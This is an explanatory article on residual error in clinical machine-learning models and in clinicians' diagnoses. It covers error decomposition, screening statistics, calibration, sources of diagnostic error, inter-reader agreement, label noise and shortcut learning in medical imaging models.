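# Residual error in clinical machine learning and in clinical judgement: how it arises, whether it can be bounded, and what it means for trust

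## What residual error is and how it is counted

Residual error is the error that a system or a person still makes in use after training and testing are over. In clinical machine learning, the system is a computer program, called a model, that learns from past patients' records, images or test results to estimate something about a new patient, such as whether a mammogram shows cancer or how likely a heart attack is within ten years. A model still makes mistakes after its developers have trained it, tuned its settings and tested it, as a doctor does after decades of practice.

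A yes-or-no diagnosis can be wrong in two ways. A false negative clears a patient who is ill, and a false positive flags a patient who is healthy. Both persist in the best-studied applications. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In one group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. In the other, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, so about one cancer in five went undetected even with AI. Researchers disagree about how much of this residual error can be removed, whether anyone can guarantee an upper limit on it, and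 whether a low rate of residual error is reason enough to trust a system whose workings nobody can follow.

Residual error differs from residual risk, a term used in medical-device regulation. The international standard for managing device risks, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), defines residual risk as the risk that remains after a manufacturer has put its risk controls in place, and risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe. A mistake that hurts nobody therefore adds to residual error but not to residual risk, and a fatal mistake adds a good deal to residual risk even if it is too rare to add much to residual error. The EU's device regulation (2017) requires manufacturers to reduce risks first by safe design where they can, then by protective measures such as alarms, and finally by warnings and training. Any remaining risk must be acceptable when weighed against the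 benefit to patients, and the manufacturer must tell users about it. The ISO standard requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify a level.

### Where a model's error comes from

Learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, splits a model's error into parts. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, do this by comparing four prediction rules: the best conceivable rule for the given inputs, the best rule that the chosen type of model can express, the rule of that type that best fits the training patients, and the rule that the training procedure actually delivers. Each step along that list can add error, so that

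error of the delivered model = irreducible error + approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

Irreducible error, also called the Bayes error, is the error rate of the best possible rule. Suppose 30% of patients with the same age, symptoms and test results have a blood clot. The best single answer for all of them is "no clot", which is wrong for 30% of them. More generally, if a share p of the patients with a given set of findings is ill, the best rule's error rate for those patients is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The Bayes error is the average of this rate over all patients.

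Mammography is a likely clinical example. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that is found before the next screening round (or within about two years of a woman's last one). In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two experienced radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers. They sorted the images into false negatives, images with minimal signs, and true negatives, in which they could see no cancer even in hindsight. A rule that receives only the image can't be expected to detect cancer in many of the true negatives.

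Some researchers suspect that AI readers are already near such a floor. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* reports that four AI systems reached AUCs between 0.921 and 0.928 on Norwegian screening data, which may indicate a plateau. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The newer version of one system gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1% for the older version, but both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. These results are weak evidence for a floor, because systems of similar design trained on similar images could also make the same avoidable errors.

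Approximation error comes from the limits of the type of model. For example, both very low and very high blood potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, so a risk score that can only rise or only fall with potassium will miss the danger at one end, however much patient data its developers collect.

Estimation error comes from learning on a limited number of patients. A model that learns to recognise a rare disease from sixty cases will pick up coincidences among them as well as real signs of the disease. For a simple type of model with d adjustable numbers and n training patients, Bottou and Bousquet give a ceiling on this error that is proportional to the square root of d/n, so halving the ceiling takes four times as many patients. They add that this rate is often pessimistic, and that under favourable conditions the error falls almost in proportion to 1/n. In medicine, enough patients may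 not be available. Rosenthal and Sabuncu (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the limits of predictability in medicine*, name privacy rules and rare conditions as obstacles to large datasets.

Optimisation error is the error that remains when training stops before reaching the best fit, for instance because a hospital's computing budget has run out. Stopping early can still be sensible when computing time is limited, because a rough fit to all the available scans may give a better model than an exact fit to some of them.

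A more flexible type of model has a smaller approximation error, but with the same patients it usually has a larger estimation error. This is the classical trade-off between underfitting, when a model is too rigid, and overfitting, when it is too flexible for its data. Some modern neural networks have so many adjustable numbers that, as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes, this trade-off would suggest they cannot learn at all, yet they do. Berner, Grohs and colleagues (2021), in *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning*, list the reason among the questions that are hard to answer with classical theory. The sum above still holds for such networks, but a test on patients measures only the total error, which does not show how much of it more data or a better model would remove.

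### The dispute over "irreducible"

The best possible prediction rule is the best only for the inputs it receives. An outcome that is hard to predict from one set of variables may be easy to predict from another, so Yan and Rahal (2025) object in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that calling some error irreducible is incomplete without naming the information available. They keep the word "aleatoric" for randomness that no research could ever remove. They call all other error epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge, and trace it to three sources: the gap between the fitted model and the true relationship, missing or badly measured inputs, and a badly measured outcome. The remaining error would be purely aleatoric only if all three sources were eliminated. Nobody can verify that they have been, so in Yan and Rahal's view nobody can know how close a field is to the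 limit of what it can predict.

When an interval cancer leaves no trace on a mammogram, missing it is an irreducible error for a program that reads mammograms, but it may not be for a clinic that could also have ordered an MRI scan. The definition of the outcome also matters. Yan and Rahal observe that asking *whether* somebody will have a child, instead of *when*, changes the amount of aleatoric error.

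An error can also seem to come from the limits of the image when a better reader would have avoided it. Dense breast tissue can hide tumours on a mammogram, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that in the Swedish trial, screening without AI found 60% of the cancers in women with extremely dense breasts. Screening with AI support found 71.1% from the same kind of image, so some of the cancers that two radiologists would have missed had apparently left visible signs.

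Rosenthal and Sabuncu argue that every non-trivial prediction in medicine has a ceiling, and that larger models, more data and more computing can bring a model up to it but not past it. New kinds of measurement can raise the ceiling, sometimes at great cost. They note that extending a weather forecast by three to five days would require atmospheric sensors with about ten times the resolution. Because of this ceiling, they advise suspicion of medical models with near-perfect results, since the task may have been artificially easy or test data may have leaked into the training set. Their case for a fixed limit is not clear-cut, because they count scarce data and limited computing power among the intrinsic sources of error, while Bottou and Bousquet's scheme treats both as reducible. They also concede that medical AI lacks tools for measuring these limits.

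The two pairs of authors disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that some randomness may never go away and that new measurements change the limit on prediction. Yan and Rahal's objection doesn't challenge the Bayes error as a mathematical quantity, which is already defined relative to given inputs. It does undermine the inference from "models using these data have stopped improving" to "this disease is unpredictable". People could easily draw that inference from findings such as the Norwegian plateau.

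### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Counting errors requires a reference standard, the finding that the counters treat as the truth. In a nine-year audit from southern Jordan, *Diagnostic Performance and Geographic Variation in Mammography Services*, the reference standard was examination of tissue under the microscope for women who had a biopsy, and documented follow-up for the rest. Reference standards contain errors of their own, and the choice of standard changes the count. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* gives results for 115,973 UK mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. Google's AI system caught 54.1% of the cancers and the first human reader 43.7%, far below the Swedish figures. Part of that gap probably comes from the long follow-up, since a tumour that surfaces three years after a clear mammogram counts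 as a miss even if it barely existed on the day. (The UK figures also describe the AI alone and one reader alone.)

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom a test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it correctly clears, as judged against a reference standard. For example, a clinic might screen 10,000 women, 80 of whom have breast cancer, with a test that has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98.5%. A woman is "recalled" if the clinic calls her back for further tests.

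| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 64 | 149 | 213 |
| Cleared | 16 | 9,771 | 9,787 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Screening misses 16 cancers and recalls about 149 healthy women. The positive predictive value, the share of recalled women who have cancer, is 64 out of 213, or about 30%. The negative predictive value, the share of cleared women who are free of cancer, is about 99.8%. These numbers are realistic. An earlier analysis of the Swedish trial, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), reported 338 cancers among 1,110 recalls in the AI group, which is also about 30%.

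The test in the table has a specificity of 98.5%, yet about seven in ten of the women it flags do not have cancer, because healthy women outnumber women with cancer by 124 to one. *In Machine Learning Predictions for Health Care the Confusion Matrix is a Matrix of Confusion* (2018) criticises sensitivity and specificity because they describe test results in patients whose condition is already known, whereas a doctor starts from the result and wants to know the condition. Predictive values give the probability that a result is correct, but they depend on how common the disease is. In the Jordanian audit, specificity was 97.4%, a little lower than in Sweden, yet the positive predictive value was 74%, mainly because about 7% of the classified examinations came from women with cancer. In such a population, the test in the table would have a positive predictive value of about 81%. A predictive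 value measured at one hospital may therefore be wrong at another, which is one consequence of what researchers call distribution shift.

### Calibration

Many models give a probability instead of a yes or a no. Calibration is how well those probabilities match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk should turn out to have the disease. The AUC cannot detect poor calibration because it depends only on how a model ranks patients. Halving every patient's risk estimate would not change the ranking, so the AUC would stay the same.

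*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, on two million patients in the UK. The AUCs were almost the same, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a 20% risk, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while Framingham, despite its slightly higher AUC, would select 206.

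The loosest form of calibration requires only that the average predicted risk match the overall rate of disease. The strictest requires a match for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues regard as utopian. A well-calibrated model can still be useless. One that gave each of the 10,000 women a risk of 0.8% would be right on average but would not help anyone decide whom to recall.

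### Weighing errors by harm

The two kinds of mistake in the table add up to 165 errors among 10,000 women, an overall error rate of 1.65%. A rule that calls every woman healthy makes 80 errors, a rate of 0.8%, so by this measure abolishing screening would roughly halve the error. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* warns of the same problem with rare heart conditions, where a model can score high accuracy by always predicting the majority outcome. The irreducible error defined earlier also has this defect when it counts all mistakes equally, because the rule that minimises it flags only patients who are more likely ill than well. The recalled women have a 30% chance of cancer on average, and many of them would therefore not be flagged.

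The absurdity disappears once the two mistakes carry different weights. Suppose that one missed cancer is as bad as w false recalls. The weighted error total is then 16w + 149 for screening and 80w for calling everyone healthy. Screening does better whenever w is above about 2.3, and few people would put a missed cancer that low. At w = 10 the totals are 309 and 800. The choice is harder when the options are closer. A more sensitive setting that found four more cancers but also caused sixty more false recalls would be worth using only for someone who puts w above 15.

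Decision curve analysis, a method for judging whether acting on a model does more good than harm, builds this weight into a quantity called net benefit. *Development and clinical application of a postoperative complication prognosis prediction model for gastric cancer patients* uses the standard formula:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t).

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, N is the number of patients, and t is the lowest risk at which a clinician would act. Acting at a risk of 10% means accepting nine false alarms for each true case. At that threshold, the screening example has a net benefit of about 0.0047, equivalent to finding 47 cancers per 10,000 women with no false recalls. Calling everyone healthy has a net benefit of zero. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning, and Large Language Models* reports that researchers seldom give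 the net benefit of models for childhood appendicitis.

No formula supplies the weight that a missed cancer should carry relative to a false alarm. *In Machine Learning Predictions for Health Care* points out that people have different thresholds for action, and that whoever publishes a model does not know what its patients value. A developer who builds in a single cut-off applies the same weighting to everybody. A woman who dreads a biopsy and a woman whose mother died of breast cancer could reasonably want different weightings.

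## How clinicians err and how well their error is known

Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value apply to a doctor's diagnoses as much as to a model's, but the counts needed to calculate them are harder to get for doctors. Developers can rerun a model on thousands of old cases. A hospital checking its doctors' error rate usually has to work out what they thought from the notes they wrote at the time. Estimates of clinicians' error therefore depend heavily on who reads the notes and what they count as a mistake.

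### How a diagnosis goes wrong

A patient came to a Swiss hospital with a fever, a racing heart and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. The doctors diagnosed erysipelas, a skin infection, and gave antibiotics. A blood test also raised the possibility of a clot in the lungs, but the patient was allergic to iodine and could not have the usual scan. When the patient's blood pressure fell that night, the doctors suspected the clot. The patient actually had necrotising fasciitis, a fast-spreading infection that destroys tissue under the skin, and needed emergency surgery the next morning. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) attributes the delayed diagnosis to misread signs on the leg and too much weight on a competing diagnosis.

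Psychologists call this anchoring, which means holding on to an early idea when new evidence should change it. A related habit is premature closure, when a doctor stops looking once an answer seems to fit. Doctors may also overestimate the chance of a disease because a recent or painful case of it comes easily to mind. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who once missed a serious diagnosis in a farmer and now sends every farmer with chest pain for an X-ray of the heart's arteries.

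Marx and colleagues found 52 patients with a diagnostic error. In 40 of them, the doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis or had considered it late. Missing or late tests contributed in 31 patients, failure to follow up an important examination finding in 30, and too much weight on another diagnosis in 26. These numbers overlap because the average error had 6.7 contributing factors.

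Case notes rarely show a doctor's reasoning, so Frey, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, recorded doctors' reasoning as they worked. They gave 24 doctors, none of them hormone specialists, five simulated patients with hormone disorders. The doctors got 52 of 111 completed cases wrong. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary practice, because the researchers chose the five hardest cases from a pilot set of ten. In 12 cases the doctor confused the disease with a similar or more common one, in 11 the doctor did not think of the relevant condition, and in nine the doctor stopped too early. One doctor diagnosed migraine without opening any laboratory results or scans. Lack of knowledge explained only eight errors, and it was no more common with the rare diseases than with the frequent ones.

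In Frey and colleagues' study, the doctors' median confidence was eight out of ten whether they were right or wrong. Doctors in a Swiss emergency department had a better sense of when they might be mistaken. In *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026) asked them to rate the difficulty of each diagnosis from one to five. Each extra point was associated with 42% higher odds that the diagnosis would later change. The odds were 70% lower when a specialist had taken part. A doctor's doubts are therefore worth acting on, though Frey and colleagues' results suggest that a confident doctor may still be wrong.

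Fatigue, time pressure and interruptions also affect decisions. In one study that Dlugos and colleagues reviewed, 63% of trainee gynaecologists made at least one unsafe decision about a patient when distracted while operating. Other errors start with the system around the doctor, for example when a test is unavailable. Marx and colleagues warn that case notes capture such failures poorly, so their list of causes probably understates them. The closest human equivalent of irreducible error is the "no-fault" error, in which a disease presents so unusually that a good doctor would miss it.

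### Bias and noise

Two groups of doctors can be equally inaccurate for different reasons. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, explain the difference with terms from a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors. Bias is the average of the errors, so it is large when most judgements miss in the same direction. Noise is the scatter among judgements that ought to be identical. For judgements on a numerical scale,

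mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Suppose three oncologists measure a tumour that is really 30 mm wide and get 24, 27 and 30 mm. Their average is 3 mm too low, so the squared bias is 9. The variance of their answers is 6, and adding the two gives a mean squared error of 15. Teaching all three to measure 3 mm wider would remove the bias, but their answers would still vary as much as before. Using the average of their answers would remove that variation but still give a width 3 mm too low.

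Some noise comes from lasting differences between doctors, such as an oncologist who always draws larger tumour outlines than a colleague. Some comes from differences in how doctors respond to particular kinds of case. Noise also arises within one doctor, who may decide differently when tired or rushed. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey in which surgeons judged the same 19 surgical cases more than once. In 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the answers changed. More than 90% of the surgeons agreed on whether to operate in only five cases.

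On a yes-or-no question, disagreement between doctors sets a minimum for their average error rate. If two doctors give opposite answers about the same patient, one of them is wrong, so if they disagree about 10% of patients, their error rates must average at least 5%. The average could be higher, because both may be wrong about patients on whom they agree.

### Disagreement between readers of images

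England's breast screening programme has two people read each mammogram, which makes disagreement easy to study. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* covers more than 400,000 women. Readers agreed less often about women with cancer than about women without it, because most healthy women's images show nothing to disagree about.

A common statistic gave the opposite impression. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

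kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two readers who call almost every image normal will agree most of the time by chance alone, so a few disagreements are enough to lower kappa. In the English data, kappa was lower for the women without cancer, even though the readers agreed about them more often.

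Experienced radiologists can also differ widely in how often they recall women for further tests. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five radiologists read the same 200 cases in a laboratory and recalled between 18.5% and 34.0% of the women. Knowing that no real patient would be affected and having no earlier images for comparison may have raised all five rates, but neither obviously explains why one radiologist recalled nearly twice as many women as another. Pathologists also differ. *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* reports good agreement on high-grade abnormal cells in the milk ducts, moderate agreement on low-grade ones, and low agreement on some other lesions.

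Most studies on this subject are much smaller than the English study. Quinn, Tryposkiadis and colleagues (2023), in *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, reviewed 79 studies, which had a median of 47 patients and four readers. Researchers' conclusions often bore little relation to the agreement they measured. Among studies with favourable conclusions about a test or its readers' agreement, kappa ranged from −0.05 to 1.00.

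### The Swiss inpatient study

The people who count diagnostic errors are usually clinicians too, and they disagree in the same way. Marx and colleagues randomly ordered the records of adults admitted to internal medicine at five Swiss hospitals in 2022. Two experienced internists then read them independently until the study had at least 50 patients with a diagnostic error, defined as a missed opportunity to make a correct and timely diagnosis. The internists settled disagreements in meetings with senior colleagues.

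Reaching that target took 347 patients. Of these, 52 (15%) had at least one diagnostic error, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.6% to 19.1%. The errors harmed 43 of the 52. Five patients suffered major harm, meaning death, permanent disability or a life-threatening event. Thirty suffered moderate harm, such as a longer stay or an invasive procedure, and eight suffered minor harm. Patients with active cancer had about twice the odds of an error, as did patients with dementia, delirium or a mental illness.

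The confidence interval accounts for chance in which patients the reviewers drew, but not for the reviewers' own judgement, which mattered at least as much. They agreed on 299 patients (86%), but for 279 of these they agreed that there was no error. Both saw an error in only 18 patients. Their kappa was 0.43, which is only moderate agreement. Gwet's AC1, a similar measure that is less sensitive to how rare errors are, was 0.84, which researchers usually call almost perfect.

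The raw numbers are more informative than either coefficient. The reviewers disagreed about 48 patients, and the team then classed 32 of them as errors. If the study had counted only the errors that both reviewers saw independently, the rate would have been about 5%. If it had counted every disputed case, the rate would have been 19%. (The published breakdown adds up to 50 patients with errors. It reaches 52 only with two cases that both reviewers marked "unsure", which the paper says the team reclassified as no error.)

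Other studies give different rates, partly because they count different things. *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?* (Newman-Toker, 2025) discusses a study at a Boston hospital that found harmful diagnostic errors in 7.2% of medical inpatients. The comparable Swiss figure is 43 out of 347, or 12.4%. Marx and colleagues suggest that their broader definition and an overrepresentation of patients with cognitive or psychiatric disorders explain part of the gap. The Boston reviewers' initial agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.52.

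Ackfeld and colleagues compared the diagnosis made in the emergency department with the one at discharge from the ward. The two differed substantially in 10.1% of 515 patients. The researchers call this a discrepancy instead of an error, because a diagnosis can change without anyone making a mistake. The discharge diagnosis, which they used as the reference standard, can also be wrong.

### The estimate of 795,000 serious harms

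*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about 795,000 Americans a year die (371,000) or become permanently disabled (424,000) after clinicians miss a dangerous disease or diagnose it late.

The researchers estimated this number indirectly. For each of 15 diseases, they multiplied the number of new cases by the share that clinicians miss at first, and then by the share of misses that end in serious harm. For stroke, 952,000 cases and a miss rate of 17.5% give about 166,000 missed strokes, of which about 94,000 lead to death or serious disability. Adding the other vascular diseases, infections and cancers brought the number harmed to 603,000. In earlier clinical studies, those three groups of disease accounted for 75.8% of serious harms, so the researchers divided 603,000 by 0.758 to cover all diseases. Simulating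 the uncertainty in these inputs gave a range of 598,000 to 1,023,000.

The weakest input is the harm per error. Most studies of missed diagnoses don't report what happened to the patients, so the researchers took an average from five studies in which 374 of 1,216 errors (30.8%) had caused death or permanent disability. They adjusted this average for each disease using weights from malpractice claims. Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023), in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, point out that two of the five studies relied on errors that doctors recalled, and doctors probably recall the worst ones. Two more used records selected for warning signs of harm. The fifth used voluntary incident reports, which probably led to an underestimate.

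Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues also object that the main estimate treats a missed secondary diagnosis as no less harmful than a missed main one. They think the true number is closer to 549,000, which Newman-Toker and colleagues got by counting only main diagnoses. They would also say that errors contributed to these harms rather than caused them, because some of the patients would have died even with a prompt diagnosis. They still accept that the problem is large and needs action.

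A 2022 federal review supplied the national estimate's miss rates for five of the diseases. In the *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022), written before the estimate, the American College of Emergency Physicians and eight other organisations object that the review used data from Spain and Switzerland, which did not train specialists in emergency medicine at the time. Their objection raises a fair doubt about applying miss rates from one country to another.

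The usual counts may also be too low. Newman-Toker reports that at two hospitals, following patients up and telephoning them revealed 18 times as many harmful diagnostic events as reviewing records did. The error rate also depends on how an error is defined. Studies of cancer can put it above 50% if a delay of a few weeks counts, but below 10% if only delays of more than six months do. Newman-Toker has since raised the national estimate to about 909,000, using more recent data on patient visits.

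The figures also depend on the denominator. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that clinicians initially miss about 11% of dangerous diseases, but that fewer than one visit in a thousand leads to serious harm from a misdiagnosis. Both figures leave out false positives, so they give some information about clinicians' sensitivity and almost none about their specificity. Doctors could lower the miss rate by scanning every patient, and the estimate would not count the harm from unnecessary tests and treatment.

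Clinicians miss unusually few heart attacks, about 1.5%, compared with 17.5% of strokes. Newman-Toker attributes the low rate to new tests, standard procedures for chest pain, and financial and regulatory incentives. This suggests that a good part of the error in diagnosing other diseases could be reduced, though some of the reduction may require new tests as well as better doctors.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

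Researchers were comparing clinicians with formulas long before machine learning reached hospitals. The American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty such comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Human judges and a formula that combined information by fixed rules predicted outcomes for the same individuals, such as success in training, reoffending after prison, or recovery from mental illness. In nearly every study, the formula did at least as well as the human judges.

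Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, supported Meehl. William Grove and colleagues covered 136 studies in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found that formulas were 13% more accurate than mental health practitioners in the most rigorous comparisons.

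Noise explains part of this advantage, since a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts. Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 that formulas fitted to psychologists' judgements, without using the true diagnoses, tended to be more accurate than the psychologists. Each formula reproduced how a psychologist generally weighed the facts, without the inconsistency.

These studies tested how well people combine information that has already been collected to answer a set question. They mostly left out the earlier work of examining a patient, choosing tests and thinking of possible diseases. That is a serious gap, because the most common failure in the Swiss hospitals was not considering the right diagnosis in time. A study in which clinicians predict whether a patient will recover cannot detect that failure. Many of the comparisons also came from psychology and education, and they usually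 reported average accuracy without accounting for the harm of different mistakes.

Meehl also recognised that a formula can miss a decisive fact. If it predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Clinicians do sometimes know such facts. But the meta-analyses suggest that they also overrule formulas for weaker reasons, because clinicians who could use everything they knew still did worse than the formulas on average. Many of these questions also apply to modern trials that compare clinicians with learned models.

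### How health systems limit clinicians' error

Before licensing a doctor to practise, a regulator checks the doctor's training and examination results. It may also require further education later. An examination measures what a doctor knows under test conditions, not how often the doctor will be wrong on a ward.

A second reading can catch individual mistakes. *Inter-institutional pathology consultations for breast cancer* examined 93 cases that pathologists at a second hospital had reviewed, and in 10 of them the two hospitals' findings differed in ways that could affect treatment. Second readers help most when they work independently. Wahid and colleagues warn that when cancer specialists meet to discuss cases, social influence can spread an error through the group, and suggest that members write down their recommendations beforehand. Even independent readers will miss the same tumour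 if they share a bias or if the image doesn't show it.

Audit compares past decisions with what happened to the patients, as when Lång and colleagues re-examined the earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers. Liability lets patients claim compensation and gives doctors a reason to be careful. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* reports that diagnostic errors account for 63% of malpractice claims against British general practitioners. However, a claim arises only after somebody believes harm has occurred, and many errors never lead to one.

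None of these safeguards establishes, with a stated confidence, an upper limit on an individual clinician's true error rate. Clinicians often see too few relevant cases for anyone even to try. A radiologist who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year might see 40 women with cancer. If the radiologist detects 32 of the cancers, the measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 90%. The problem is far worse for rarer diseases. Newman-Toker and colleagues put the initial miss rate for spinal abscess at 62%, but the United States has only about 14,000 cases a year, so hardly any doctor sees enough of them for anyone to measure that doctor's miss rate.

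## How learned models err

Developers train most diagnostic models on past cases that carry a label, such as an X-ray marked "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The model gives each case a score, and a formula called the loss function turns the gap between score and label into a penalty. The training program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, to lower the average penalty. This penalty measures how well the scores match the labels, not whether patients have the disease. A model can therefore reach a low average penalty by copying wrong labels, by predicting something that only resembles what doctors want to know, by relying on an irrelevant clue, or by failing a few patients while doing well on the rest.

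### Wrong labels

Labelling hundreds of thousands of X-rays by hand is expensive, so several large public collections use labels that software extracted from radiologists' written reports. In one example from *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025), the report ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the software misread the negative and labelled the X-ray as pneumonia.

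Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check the labels of 120 images from each of two collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels, and for pneumonia the agreement ranged from 15% to 45%. In CheXpert, at least one radiologist rejected the label of 70 images, and for 64 of these the original report supported the radiologist. Most of these errors therefore came from the software that extracted the labels from the reports, rather than from the doctors who wrote them. The overall agreement rate may not hold for the full collections, because the researchers drew equal numbers of images from six categories, some common and some rare. The two radiologists also disagreed with each other on a fifth of the images.

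Wrong labels distort testing as well as training. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) reports simulations in which labelling errors systematically lowered a model's measured performance. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 X-rays show pneumonia, and that the labelling software finds all 100 but also labels 45 (5%) of the other 900 as pneumonia. A perfect model would flag the 100 real cases and none of the 45 false ones. Its measured sensitivity would be 100 out of 145, or 69%, and a model that had learned to copy the software's mistakes would score higher.

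Labels made by experts also depend on what the experts could see. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had radiologists label 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge twice, once from the image alone and once from the written report. Of the 794 findings marked present on the images, 59% were negative according to the reports. Of the 618 findings in the reports, 40% were negative according to the images. The doctors who write reports know the patient's history and someone labelling only the image does not, so neither set of labels is simply wrong. But the choice of labels can determine which model looks best. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the rankings of one family of models under the two sets of labels were almost unrelated.

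### Predicting the wrong thing

A model can also mislead doctors when every label is correct. In 1995 the computer scientist Rich Caruana was helping to build models that would tell doctors which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The labels recorded which past patients had died. A neural network predicted these deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86. Another program trained on the same data produced rules that people could read, and one of them was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The likely reason, doctors said, was that they often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that followed a model with this rule would have given these patients low priority for that treatment.

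*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) uses this case to define target specification bias, a mismatch between the quantity that the labels record and the quantity that decision makers want to know. The records showed which patients died under the care they received, but the doctors wanted to know which patients would be most likely to die if everyone received the same care. Larger datasets and cleaner records do not remove this mismatch, and a model that predicted every label correctly would still have it.

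Tal gives a similar example from skin cancer, where the labels are biopsy results. Black patients in the United States are typically diagnosed at a later stage than white patients, so their early cancers may be underrepresented in the data even if pathologists read every biopsy correctly. In that case, a model that accurately predicts who will get a positive biopsy is partly predicting who gets prompt attention from a doctor.

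Whether the mismatch counts as an error depends on the model's purpose. A hospital forecasting next month's deaths would want to predict outcomes under the care patients actually receive, and Caruana's network would have suited that purpose. For treatment decisions, Tal's argument is hard to refute, but the mismatch is difficult to correct because nobody can observe how a patient would have fared under different care. Developers have to estimate this using assumptions about cause and effect, which can also be wrong.

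### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a clue that accompanies a disease in the training data but isn't part of the disease. Doctors treat some collapsed lungs by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a drain. A model can lower its loss by detecting the drain, which is often easier to see than the faint edge of the lung. It will do well in tests on patients like those in the training data, but it may miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

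*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists other documented shortcuts, including surgeons' ink marks on skin, the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray, and the make of an MRI scanner. *RoentMod* (2025) adds that a model trained to recognise several diseases may use signs of one disease as a clue to another.

Hospital images contain many such clues. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to tell which of four public collections a chest X-ray came from. It was correct for 98.5% of the X-rays, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The clues probably included text on the images, scanner hardware and image processing. The experiment shows that these clues are easy to learn, although it does not prove that any diagnostic model uses them. A model would gain from learning them wherever one hospital has more cases of a disease than another.

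Shortcuts also affect tests of newer models that answer questions about images. *MedQA-MM* (2026) describes test images in which an arrow points to the abnormality, or measurement marks reveal its size. A model can answer questions about these images correctly without being able to find the abnormality on an unmarked scan.

### Subgroups hidden by a good average

A model's overall error rate can be low even if it often fails on a small group of patients. If it is wrong for half the patients in a group that makes up 1% of the total, those errors add only half a percentage point to the overall rate. Developers usually look for such failures by comparing results across age, sex or ethnic groups, but the group on which a model fails may not match any category in the records.

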